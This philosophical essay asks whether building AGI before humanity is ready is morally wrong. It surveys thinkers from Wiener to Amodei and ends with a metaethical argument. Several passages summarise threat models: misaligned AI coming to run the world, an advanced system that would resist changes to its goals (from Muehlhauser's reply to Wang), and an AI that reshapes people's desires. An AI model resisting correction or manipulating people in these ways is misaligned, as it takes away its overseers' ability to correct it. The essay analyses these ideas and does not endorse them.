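# Is It Wrong to Build Artificial General Intelligence Before Humanity Is Ready?

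## The objection and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly all of them. Companies are now trying to build AGI. Many people think they should not, or at least not yet, because humanity knows too little, governs itself too badly or is too immature to live with the result. This readiness objection is the claim that it is morally wrong to build AGI before humanity is ready for it.

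The objection has three parts: an act, a verdict and a condition. The act is building AGI, which involves thousands of people who design chips, gather data, train models and fund the work, so an objector has to say which of them count as building it. The verdict is "wrong", which is stronger than "risky" or "unwise". A man who bets his neighbour's savings on a horse has done wrong, whereas he would only be unwise to bet his own. The condition is "before humanity is ready", where readiness means whatever knowledge, institutions or character the objector thinks must come first. Objectors differ widely on what readiness requires, and some never specify it.

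Without the condition "before humanity is ready", the objection would be a call for a permanent ban. Someone who wouldn't want AGI even in ten thousand years, because he is attached to human life as it is, supports such a ban, and no amount of preparation would meet his objection. But someone who objects only because humanity isn't ready should explain what would change her mind.

Without its moral verdict, the objection is only a prediction, because a person can expect AGI to go badly without blaming anyone for it. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to replace human beings altogether. Yet he thought people's main job in this century would be to pass laws that kept the robot industries cooperative, as the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) reported in *Why the future doesn't need us*.

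The readiness objection applies even to well-run laboratories, so it is not a complaint about one company's conduct. A complaint about hidden accidents or rushed tests would no longer apply once the laboratory stopped, and it may never have applied to a better-run rival.

### From Wiener to Yudkowsky

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised this concern when learning machines could do little more than play board games. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He cited checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. He worried that because machines work faster than people can follow, human criticism of what they do may come long after it could have helped. An off switch does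 not solve this, because the operator may not know in time that he should use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

Wiener concluded from this that human understanding of machines should develop at the same pace as their performance. He called the problem a moral one and compared it to slavery, in which an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient but cannot fully have both. He also thought it naive to assume that the faster people use new powers, the better. But he did not call it wrong to build learning machines.

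The astronomer Carl Sagan shifted the condition from the machine to the species. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, an essay of the late 1970s on listening for radio signals from other worlds, he wrote that humanity was passing through a "technological adolescence", and that a single message from space would prove a civilisation can survive it, since the senders had done so. The dangers he listed were nuclear arsenals, national hatreds, growing populations, hunger and environmental damage. He did not list thinking machines. Years later, in a commentary for his television series *Cosmos*, reproduced in *Our Technological Adolescence*, he named computers, along with rockets and nuclear technology, as tools that could carry people to the stars or destroy their civilisation.

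Comparing humanity to an adolescent is appealing but a little misleading. A species has no biological schedule for growing up as a teenager does, so the comparison alone is not a reason to think that waiting will make humanity mature.

Sagan wanted more rockets, but Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems who had designed widely used software, wanted some technologies left unbuilt. In *Wired* in April 2000, he singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and turn one accident into many. He quoted Sagan at length on the civilisations that set limits for themselves and the ones that perish. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and, to that end, limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He wrote that if humanity had gained more collective wisdom over the past few thousand years,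 the powers it was about to unleash would be much less troubling. He also wrote that if he came to believe his own work on software made the world more dangerous, he would be morally obligated to stop.

Joy's essay contains all the parts of the readiness objection, but they are scattered, and AI is only one of the technologies it warns about. Within months, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

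In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that, faced with the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly make themselves smarter, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The Financial Times quoted the passage, which goes on to describe the mismatch between the power of the plaything and the immaturity of human conduct, in *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Bostrom agreed that a single child should put the bomb down. But he pictured many children, each with a separate trigger and no adult nearby, and he thought the chance that all of them would have the sense to do so was almost negligible. So he asked for competence instead: better analysis of the situation, more research on safety, and more people who take the long run seriously. His case shows that a person can be quite sure that humanity is unready and still not make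 restraint their main advice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection central to his case. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky, who had spent about twenty years trying to get the industry to take the danger seriously, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He replied in TIME with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a system, which would be lowered as methods improved. He also wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules.

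Yudkowsky's reason was that the first serious mistake with a superhuman system would also be the last, since nobody would be left to learn from it. "We are not ready," he wrote. His demand was by far the hardest of the five, but it was still conditional. He allowed that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation and new scientific insights. Like Wiener, he thought people mainly lacked an understanding of the machine, and only partly the maturity that concerned Sagan. He did scold the chief executive of Microsoft for boasting that he had made Google "dance", but he treated the boast as a symptom of how lightly everyone was taking the problem.

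### How close, and close to what

The objection concerns the order of two events, the arrival of AGI and humanity's readiness for it. Estimates of when AGI will arrive have always varied. Joy, going by trends in computing power, thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. Bostrom told Oxford University Press (2014) that the median expert in a survey he had helped to run gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, though he added that it could come much sooner or much later. The experts answered before any of today's systems existed, so their median shows what they expected then and does not measure how close the systems of 2026 are to AGI.

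People have said even less about the second date, when humanity will be ready. Yudkowsky estimated that more than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. That points to the 2050s or later, which is close to the survey's mid-century median for AGI. On these estimates, if AGI arrives any earlier than the median, it arrives before humanity is ready. The guesses are too rough to rely on, but comparing them shows that an objector need not believe AGI is imminent, only that humanity is preparing for it more slowly than it is building it.

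### From "is" to "ought"

Even if everyone agreed that AGI will arrive before humanity is ready for it, it would not follow from that alone that building it is wrong. The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step.

An ordinary case shows what he meant. Someone is putting up a shelf at two in the morning with a loud drill, while a neighbour sleeps behind a thin wall. Most people would conclude that one ought not to drill, but they are relying on an unstated premise, that one ought not to wake people for the sake of a shelf. A man who rejects that premise can accept all these facts and keep drilling without contradicting himself. Measuring the noise more exactly will not change his mind. Philosophers still argue over whether facts alone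 can establish what one ought to do, but in practice an argument that moves from facts to an obligation has a moral premise, stated or not.

Yudkowsky's argument has the same structure. The claim that "if somebody builds this, everyone will die" doesn't imply anything about what anyone should do unless we add that it is wrong to kill everyone, or to run a serious risk of it. Nearly everybody accepts that premise, so it goes unnoticed. People notice it when the odds of everyone dying are lower, or when they disagree about whether that outcome would be a loss at all.

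Over dinner, Joy raised Kurzweil's forecast that humans would merge with their robots with his friend Danny Hillis, a builder of supercomputers whose knowledge of the physical sciences he respected more than anyone's. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He had already said publicly that he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Joy came away thinking that Hillis was at peace with the process and its risks, while he himself was not. They may have disagreed partly about the facts, since "gradually" is itself a forecast. But Hillis did not say that the merger would never happen. The two men expected something broadly similar and disagreed about whether it was troubling.

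### Two ways a moral claim can matter

If facts alone do not yield the verdict, it is fair to ask what the verdict is good for. A moral claim can matter either because people learn from it what to expect or because they act differently as a result.

Suppose a lodger finds a diary in the attic. Its owner died long ago and left no family, and nobody will ever know or care whether she reads it. If she puts it back because she thinks it is wrong to read another person's diary, that belief has changed what she does without changing what she expects to happen. Now suppose the diary belongs to her landlady and the lodger has no wish to read it, but she learns how strongly the household feels about reading other people's diaries. She acts as she would have anyway, but she now expects a row if another lodger opens it.

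Strictly speaking, in the landlady's house she predicts from what other people believe about right and wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether wrongness itself, apart from anyone's belief in it, could ever improve a forecast.

Whether the readiness objection is correct is likewise a separate question from how much influence it has. An engineer may resign because she thinks the work is wrong, yet expect AGI to arrive on the same day as if she had stayed. An investor who thinks the objection is nonsense may still use its popularity among engineers to estimate how many will resign, and leave his money where it is. The two questions therefore need different tests. If the laboratories carry on building, that is evidence about how much influence the objectors have, not evidence that they misjudged what AGI would bring. An objector might also be right in every forecast without ever having changed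 a decision.

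## What it would mean for humanity to be ready

There is no official list of conditions that humanity must meet to be ready for AGI. People who say that humanity isn't ready have at least four different conditions in mind, and humanity could meet some but not others.

### Four conditions and how to test them

Technical readiness means that people can make such a system safe. A fair test is whether the builders can show sceptical outsiders, before they build, that the chance of catastrophe is below a figure they named in advance. Demanding proof that the system will never cause a disaster would be less fair, because no engineer can offer that even for a bridge.

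Institutional readiness means that states and companies can govern AGI systems and coordinate with one another. If one laboratory found a dangerous fault and stopped work, its rivals would need to stop too, and someone would need to find out if they didn't. Unless both conditions hold, institutions aren't ready, however good the engineering is.

Moral readiness means that people know well enough what goals to give the machines. It is the hardest condition to test, because anyone who could judge whether people are ready is also one of the people being judged. One rough test is whether the people giving an instruction would be content for something far more capable than themselves to carry it out exactly as given and irreversibly, and few political programmes would pass it.

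Procedural readiness means the people who would live with the result have agreed to it. In principle, one could test this by asking them and counting the answers, but somebody has to decide who gets asked, how large a majority is enough, and whether people can change their minds later.

Suppose that the Athenians of the fifth century BC had acquired an AGI that did exactly what their assembly told it to do. Suppose also that every rival city honoured a treaty on its use, and inspectors could check that they did. After debating for a year, the citizens voted overwhelmingly to switch the machine on. They then told it to get more silver out of the mines at Laurion, where slaves did the digging. The AGI would have done this flawlessly without anyone breaking the treaty, but the Athenians would have given it the wrong goal. Most of them would never have noticed, because few of them thought slavery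 was wrong.

Their vote looks even worse because women, slaves and resident foreigners had no part in it. A society that is mistaken about who matters will probably also be mistaken about whom to ask. If the Athenians had freed their slaves but been unable to control the machine, they would have asked for something decent and got something else. The Athenians were about as sure of their values as people are today, which should trouble anyone who assumes that people now would pass the moral test.

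### What the objectors ask for

Karnofsky's (2023) conditions for readiness in *We're Not Ready* are mostly technical. He worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims people did not intend, at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers reached advanced AI soon and on roughly their present course. He argued that protection would require much better information security, which could take years to build, and scientific breakthroughs whose timing nobody can predict. He thought even decades of hard work might not be enough.

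Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause general improvements in AI, including work on the hardware and algorithms that contribute to them. The pause would end once it was clear how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and it would resume before anyone went past that point. Humanity could therefore be ready for the next model but not the one after it. This makes readiness easier to judge, because people only have to decide whether the next step is safe and don't yet have to say what would make AGI safe.

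He was much less sure about the pauses that governments might actually impose. If only some countries stopped, researchers might move to the others. If the rules relied on honesty, the people most worried about the danger might drop out and leave the work to those who worried least. Humanity may therefore need fairly capable institutions before it can carry out a pause meant to make it ready.

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness until October 2024, when he resigned and the company disbanded his team. He used "readiness" to mean roughly the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI in a safe, secure and beneficial way. He judged that OpenAI, the other leading laboratories and the world all lacked it. His definition includes the technical and institutional conditions, and the word "beneficial" adds the moral one, though it leaves open what counts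 as a benefit. The definition becomes harder to meet as systems become more capable.

Brundage's judgement about 2024 supports the readiness objection only if people still won't be ready when AGI arrives, because the objection depends on whether AGI or readiness comes first.

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) calls for three of the four conditions. He wants people to build controllable AI tools instead of AGI, and would consider more independent systems only once people have the scientific understanding and governance needed to build them safely. Even then, he thinks humanity as a whole should make the decision deliberately, instead of leaving it to a race between companies and states.

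In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the same essay, *Keep The Future Human*, he argues that no institution today could develop AGI without inviting attack. Other powers would see an uncontrolled system as a danger to everyone, and a controlled one as a danger to anyone who didn't own it. If he is right, solving only the technical problem of control could make matters worse, because rival states would fear an obedient AGI.

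Aguirre also suggests asking of each danger he lists, from mass surveillance to new weapons, whether AGI would make it possible on a new scale, whether somebody would gain by it, and whether institutions exist that would effectively prevent it. If the answers are yes, yes and no, there is a problem. These questions are useful for finding weak spots, but they are a poor test of when humanity is ready. Courts and police have never eliminated burglary, and most people still think their towns are fit to live in. Anyone using the questions as a test of readiness would have to say how much prevention is enough.

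The best-known attempt to write conditions down is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

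The prohibition is on superintelligence, so a person could sign and still accept AGI that stopped at roughly human level. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, not just that it can be. A researcher might believe that a safe method exists but doubt that a hurried company would use it, so the scientific condition also requires a prediction about how institutions will behave. The signatories say the prohibition must not end before both conditions hold, but they don't promise that it will end then, so someone who wants a permanent ban can sign alongside someone who wants a five-year delay.

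The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him in the institute's announcement and reports a poll that the institute released alongside it. In the poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute is an interested party and polled only one country, but many of those people seem to have made their consent depend on what scientists conclude, so meeting the technical condition might do much to meet the procedural one. The signatories didn't say what percentage would count as "strong" or whose public had to agree.

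Neither of the two conditions covers goals, which some people think are the whole problem. They argue that engineers may one day get a machine to do what its operator intends (intent alignment), but nobody knows what the operator ought to intend, because people want incompatible things and have no agreed way to settle which goals are right. This hardly matters with a weak tool, but a small moral error does more damage as the tool gets more powerful, and with a superintelligence the error could become permanent. They conclude that people must not build a superintelligence until they know what their own goals should be.

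The argument is strong against anyone who thinks an obedient machine would be safe, but it sets too strict a condition for readiness. Philosophers have disagreed about the good for more than two thousand years, so requiring people to settle moral philosophy first amounts to a permanent ban. A weaker version would require only that people avoid choices they can't reverse, which they could do while still disagreeing about nearly everything else. But that version depends mostly on the other conditions, since people can avoid irreversible choices only if they can control the machine and stop one another from using it to impose their own moral views by force.

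### Does a species grow up?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also doubts that humanity is ready for AGI, and his company is building it. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilisation only one question, she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and that it was deeply unclear whether our social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity" to handle what was coming. He used "adulthood" for the state of a civilisation that had come through this passage.

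Amodei's doubts are chiefly about systems, which puts him close to the institutional meaning of readiness. He asked for limited rules now, and stronger ones if evidence of imminent and concrete danger appeared, but he did not conclude that building AGI is wrong. A few weeks later Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, quoted Amodei's sentence about maturity in support of an international moratorium. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei had in effect recommitted to racing because others would go ahead regardless. All three men could accept the sentence about maturity, so their disagreement must be about something else.

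Some people go further and say that humanity is not "developmentally" ready. For a child, the word means something fairly definite. A doctor who says that a three-year-old isn't ready to cross a road alone knows from thousands of other children roughly when most of them learn, and can expect this child to learn too unless something goes wrong. We have no such comparison for humanity, because nobody has watched other species invent AGI and recorded when they learned to cope with it. This is why Amodei wishes he had the aliens' answer.

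It is also unclear what part of humanity would mature. People mature and then die, and a baby born this year is no wiser than one born a thousand years ago. Knowledge and institutions do build up over generations, largely outside any one person's head, in libraries, courts, treaties, tested methods and the habits that parents pass on. They can grow for centuries, but people can destroy much of this in a decade. If humanity develops at all, it develops in these ways, and an objector would do better to say which knowledge or institutions are missing. The word "developmentally" adds only the suggestion that humanity will mature if we wait.

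### Time or exposure

Preparation takes time, even if time alone doesn't prepare anyone. Aguirre thinks humanity might find ways to adapt to AGI, but only with much more time than it has on its present course. Karnofsky estimated that the technical work would take decades. Both assume that people would use the years well. In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argued that a pause is useful only if people spend it building institutions that will reduce the risk once it ends, and that otherwise it could do harm. Karnofsky warned that if a pause covered only large training runs while chips and methods kept improving, progress after it ended might be much faster than it would have been without a pause.

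Others think that people can become ready for AGI only by living with it. In April 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran a nonprofit that studied AGI safety, asked the AGI researcher Pei Wang whether the world should speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities, and Wang said no. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) sets out the case for becoming ready through exposure more fully than most later versions.

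Wang's answer followed from his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. An adaptive system forms new goals from its experience, so its designers can't fix its conduct in advance by choosing its initial goals. They have to raise it much as parents raise children, and parents can't choose to have only babies who will never commit a crime. Wang expected researchers to learn most of the right upbringing by interacting with "baby AGIs", because nobody can work it out from theory alone. He therefore thought it impossible to make AGI safe before knowing how to build it, and he thought nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow down. He also didn't guarantee safety, because even a well-taught system can do damage through ignorance in an unfamiliar situation.

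Muehlhauser had two main replies. The first was that much safety work, such as finding out what people want and how a machine could learn it, doesn't require an AGI to practise on. The second was that an advanced system would have a reason to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. If that is right, developers have to succeed in teaching the system the right goals before it is capable enough to resist having them changed.

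OpenAI has defended gradual release on grounds similar to Wang's. In 2023, the company argued that releasing a series of steadily more capable systems gives people and governments time to understand and adapt, and lets developers correct their mistakes as they go. This argument is most convincing for institutions, because legislators write poor rules for products nobody has used, and no committee could have foreseen all the ways schoolchildren would use chatbots.

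But people can learn from exposure only if they survive their first mistakes. Muehlhauser asked Wang whether researchers should also make bird flu deadlier to humans, on the principle that more research always brings more safety. Wang's reply did not address the example. Parents can safely learn by raising children because children are small. One reader of the exchange pointed out that we are bad at raising even children, although we know their drives and physical limits. Another answered that most children grow up to be ordinary people, not monsters, which prompted the question of how dangerous an ordinary person with superhuman power would be. Yudkowsky takes the objection to learning from exposure to its extreme, claiming that the first serious error with a superhuman system would also be the last.

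Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of systems carries a 5 per cent chance of a mistake that nobody survives. The chance of surviving twenty generations is then about 36 per cent (0.95^20). If each generation instead taught people enough to halve the risk from the next, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent. So the case for exposure depends on whether lessons reduce the danger faster than growing capability adds to it, and nobody has measured either rate. A clean record wouldn't settle the matter, because a society that ran a 5 per cent risk four times would still have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving.

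Wang was right that researchers can learn about alignment by studying real systems. By 2023 Karnofsky, who wanted a pause, thought they could learn a huge amount from the systems they already had. But that weakens the argument for building larger ones immediately, because researchers still had much to learn from the existing ones. Karnofsky's small steps with pauses between them were meant to give researchers both time and experience with more capable systems. Even so, he thought that training a model only slightly larger than the best of 2023 added to the danger, because someone could steal and release it, and others could later make it more capable.

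### When unreadiness is a pretext

For much of the twentieth century, colonial powers told the people they ruled that they weren't ready for self-government. In Resolution 1514, the UN General Assembly (1960) declared that a lack of "political, economic, social or educational preparedness" should never serve as "a pretext for delaying ...".

The United Nations' *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* records the debate. Australia and New Zealand agreed with Britain that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase and that each territory had its own circumstances. Australia cited the tremendous physical difficulties of eastern New Guinea, and said that without its administration the people there would have had no immediate hope of governing themselves. Britain said that 14 of its territories had fewer than 100,000 inhabitants, who needed to think carefully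 about their future. Some of these difficulties were real, but the governments that judged whether a territory was ready would lose it once they said yes, and they had given no date by which they expected to do so. The resolution passed by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States.

The delegates set no deadline to replace the open-ended condition. They voted 47 to 29, with 22 abstentions, against a Soviet amendment that would have required independence everywhere by the end of 1961. They then adopted a text that called for immediate steps.

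A readiness condition can therefore work as a permanent refusal, even when the people who impose it think they are being responsible. The risk is greatest when nobody has said what would satisfy the condition and the judge gains from delay. Karnofsky's version does fairly well because he said what would end his pause, at least as far as the next step. The signatories of October 2025 gave conditions but didn't name a judge or a review date. The demand that humanity first settle its goals does worst, because nobody can say what meeting it would look like. A government or company that was ahead might welcome a pause that kept its rivals from catching up. More often, though, the judge gains from building, because the companies that now decide whether they are ready stand to profit from deciding that they are.

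The comparison fails because the two cases put different people at risk. A colony that asked for independence wanted to run its own affairs, and if its new government turned out badly, most of the harm fell on the people who had claimed the right to try, although wars and refugees did cross borders. A laboratory that builds AGI too early endangers people who had no part in the decision. The effects of delay also differ. The General Assembly held that subjecting a people to foreign rule was itself a denial of human rights, so every year of waiting for independence continued a wrong. Waiting for AGI doesn't leave anyone under foreign rule, although people may die whom AGI could have saved, which is a serious consideration.

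The General Assembly no longer required peoples to be prepared for independence, but it still required their consent. It told the colonial powers to hand over authority in accordance with the "freely expressed will and desire" of the peoples concerned. A company that cited the resolution to argue that it need not prove humanity is ready would still need humanity's consent to go ahead.

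## What "wrong" could mean, and whether a moral claim must predict anything

Suppose everyone agreed on what readiness requires and that humanity doesn't have it. If an objector then said that building AGI now is dangerous, her listeners would know roughly what to look out for. If she added that it is also wrong, they might not be able to name anything new to expect. Some people conclude that the word "wrong" adds nothing. Whether they are right depends partly on what the word means, and philosophers have never agreed about that.

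### Five readings of one sentence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* opens with the questions of whether any claim about what people should do is true and, if so, whether it is true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. Philosophers' answers to these questions lead to at least five readings of "building AGI now is wrong".

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought in 1903 that goodness was a simple property that no natural science could define. If wrongness is like that, then "building AGI now is wrong" is true when building AGI now has this extra property, beyond all the facts about machines, deaths and feelings. On most accounts such a property doesn't cause anything, so we can't observe it directly. But nearly everyone who believes in it also thinks that two acts can't differ in wrongness unless they differ in some ordinary way too. So if a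 reliable adviser told someone only that building AGI now is wrong, they could infer that there was a victim, a broken promise or a serious risk, and look for it.

Other philosophers identify wrongness with something that scientists could study. If "wrong" means "leaves conscious creatures worse off than some other available choice", then building AGI now is wrong if it would leave them worse off than waiting. This reading gives us the most evidence to look for, although nobody will ever be able to observe both outcomes. Moore objected that a person can accept any such description of an act and still sensibly ask whether the act is wrong. For example, an engineer might believe that AGI would make people freer but less happy, and not know whether that makes it wrong to build.

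The objector may only be reporting her own standards or her society's. Her claim is then true if those standards forbid building AGI now. If she means her own standards, we can expect her to turn down a job at an AGI laboratory, and if she means her society's, we could check them with a survey. But if each speaker reports only personal standards, an objector who says "it's wrong" and a laboratory director who says "it isn't" may both be telling the truth, even though they think they are contradicting each other.

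Standards can also change, a problem Yudkowsky tried to address in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008). The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that by "I should do it" Yudkowsky meant "I would try to do it if I were fully informed". Yudkowsky disagreed and described two calculators. One calculates 2 + 3. The other calculates what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so any number it displays is correct. He thought people were like the first. When they ask what is right, they are asking a fixed and enormously complicated question about how to keep people from getting hurt, how everyone can have more fun, and many other things that they couldn't write down. He worried about an AI that satisfied people's desires by changing them into ones that were easier to satisfy. If his view is correct, a company couldn't make it right to build AGI by using a persuasive chatbot to get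 everyone's approval.

Ord replied that he couldn't see where each person's question came from, and that philosophers would commonly call the position moral relativism. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky took the question to be the same for all humans. This matters because, if the objector and the laboratory director have different questions built into them, they are talking past each other again.

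The philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that people who call something wrong are expressing a feeling, as a theatre audience does by booing, rather than stating a fact. R. M. Hare later compared moral judgements to commands that the speaker is willing to apply to everyone in the same position, himself included. A boo or a command is neither true nor false, though it may be insincere or rest on bad information. It also predicts nothing, but a listener can use it to predict what the speaker will do, since someone who boos a play is unlikely to see it again.

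One difficulty with this reading is that people can use "wrong" without expressing disapproval. A chip salesman can say "if building AGI now is wrong, then so is selling chips to the people who build it", and then deny that building it is wrong. He has used the word twice without disapproving of either activity. Simon Blackburn's theory, quasi-realism, tries to explain how moral judgements can be attitudes rather than beliefs and still behave like beliefs in speech. In *Ethical Pragmatism*, Donelson jokingly compares this to an actor playing a part on television.

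J. L. Mackie took a bleaker view in 1977. He thought that people who call an act wrong mean to state an objective fact, but that there are no such facts, so they are always mistaken. The only thing his theory leads us to expect is that people will keep making this mistake. The theory implies that nobody has a moral duty to stop building AGI, but that is little comfort to a laboratory, because it also implies that nobody has a moral duty not to burn down an orphanage.

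Philosophers don't agree on what "wrong" means. *Realism and Rationality* (Garfinkel, 2019) cites a survey in which about a quarter of the philosophers who specialise in ethics called themselves anti-realists, meaning roughly that they don't think there are facts about what anyone should do. An argument that "wrong" is an empty word therefore has to hold for more than one reading of the word.

### The demand that beliefs predict something

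The argument that moral beliefs are empty is short:

1. A belief that makes no difference to what its holder anticipates is idle.
2. A purely moral belief makes no difference to what its holder anticipates.
3. So a purely moral belief is idle.

Most people who say that building AGI now is wrong also predict that it will go badly, and that prediction affects what they expect to see. Without it, the purely moral claim that remains might be "it is wrong to run a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone in order to cure diseases sooner". Two people could disagree about that while agreeing about the odds, the cures and everything else that either of them will ever see.

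The first premise is close to Yudkowsky's rule in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* (2007). He described two people arguing over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Both expect a recorder left by the tree to play back the same thing, so they are arguing about a word. He also imagined a professor who teaches students that a novelist is "retropositional". The students can repeat the term in an exam, but they don't know what to expect in the novels. Yudkowsky's advice was to ask what a belief leads you to expect, or better, what it rules out, and to drop the belief if the answer is nothing.

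Ayer had been stricter in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). According to his verification principle, a sentence states a fact for a given person only if that person knows what observations would lead him to accept or reject it. Ayer exempted statements that are true by definition, in which he included all of mathematics. He concluded that moral statements state no facts, because they are not true by definition and observation cannot test them. In his view, saying "stealing is wrong" tells us no more about stealing than saying "stealing!" in a tone of horror.

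Under Ayer's theory of meaning, a sentence that fails his test is neither true nor false. Yudkowsky was offering advice about which beliefs to keep. A belief that fails his test may still mean something, but its holder has probably lost track of what it was supposed to be about. Unlike Ayer, Yudkowsky thinks that moral questions have better and worse answers, and he has spent years telling people what they ought not to build. Using his rule to dismiss every moral claim therefore takes it further than he does.

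Ayer's principle appears to fail its own test. No observation would lead anybody to accept or reject it, and it doesn't look true by definition. In the 1946 second edition of his book, Ayer replied that he did mean it as a definition, though not an arbitrary one. But people can reject a definition, and an objector has good reason to reject one that makes her most serious statements meaningless.

Yudkowsky's rule avoids that problem because it is only advice, but the advice is that you *should* get rid of idle beliefs. If every "should" is idle, this one is too. Garfinkel similarly objects to anti-realism that if there are no facts about what anyone should believe, it can't be a fact that anyone should believe in anti-realism. The natural defence is that Yudkowsky's rule is a tip for people who want accurate expectations. That seems right, but then the rule gives nobody a reason to drop a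 belief they hold for some other purpose.

### Beliefs for choosing with

Moral beliefs do have another purpose, which is to help people choose, as the lodger's belief about diaries helped her. The philosopher David Enoch, whom Garfinkel quotes, describes a law student who is thinking of giving up law for philosophy. She can try to find out how happy she would be in either career, what she would earn and how disappointed her father would be. After answering all of that, she still has to ask what it makes most sense to do. Enoch thinks that people can stop deliberating about particular things but can't stop deliberating altogether.

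Even if an engineer with a job offer from a laboratory had a perfect forecast for each choice, she couldn't learn from it which future to prefer or what she is morally permitted to do to bring it about.

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he puts in his basket. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has made a mistake in his shopping. A moral belief is a bit like the shopping list in that it is meant to guide action, so predicting nothing is not a defect in it.

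The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess is that all of ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do, rather than a way of describing the world. He includes the ethics done by people who believe they are discovering moral facts.

This defence could also protect beliefs that people keep because they are comforting, such as faith in a lucky charm, since those beliefs needn't predict anything either. One difference is that people can find mistakes in moral beliefs without observing anything. Carlsmith gives three claims that many people accept: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally important difference between the two cases. These claims conflict, so people have to give up at least one. Carlsmith admits that it is harder to explain why if there are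 no moral facts, because someone who thinks he is free to do as he likes may not care about the conflict. So moral beliefs can be tested for consistency, but people can ignore that test more easily than an astronomer can ignore a failed prediction of an eclipse.

Donelson goes further and argues that people don't make choices based on moral facts, even if such facts exist. He imagines a being called Delphi that knows everything. People use its answers to cure diseases and travel into deep space. Then Delphi announces that slavery is always permissible and that parents have a duty to kill their firstborn. Some people decide that Delphi isn't omniscient and others believe what it said, but nobody kills a child. Donelson concludes that people can deliberate about how to live without asking which moral claims are true.

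Much of the force of Donelson's example comes from its subject. Almost everyone is more certain that killing children is wrong than that any oracle is reliable. Few people are that certain about AGI, and if Delphi said that building it now was wrong, many engineers would probably stop work immediately. Some would treat the statement as evidence about the consequences, since Delphi also knows how everything turns out. But an engineer who already knew the odds and was torn over whether they were acceptable might defer to Delphi on the moral question alone. Donelson's example shows that people would overrule an oracle when they are certain, but it doesn't show what they would do when they are unsure.

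### Whether wrongness explains anything

The second premise, that purely moral beliefs predict nothing, is true, but a single belief in physics also predicts nothing by itself. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, you drop a bowling ball from a roof and want to know when you will hear the crash. You need to know both how strongly gravity accelerates the ball (9.8 metres per second per second) and how high the building is (about 120 metres) to predict that you will hear it after about five seconds. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued more than a century ago that a physicist never tests a hypothesis by itself, only along with many others that he takes for granted.

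Moral claims can also yield predictions when combined with other assumptions. Suppose that building AGI now is wrong, and that Ruth, an engineer working on AGI, can tell when something is wrong and won't do it. Then Ruth will resign. If she hasn't resigned by next year, at least one of those assumptions was false.

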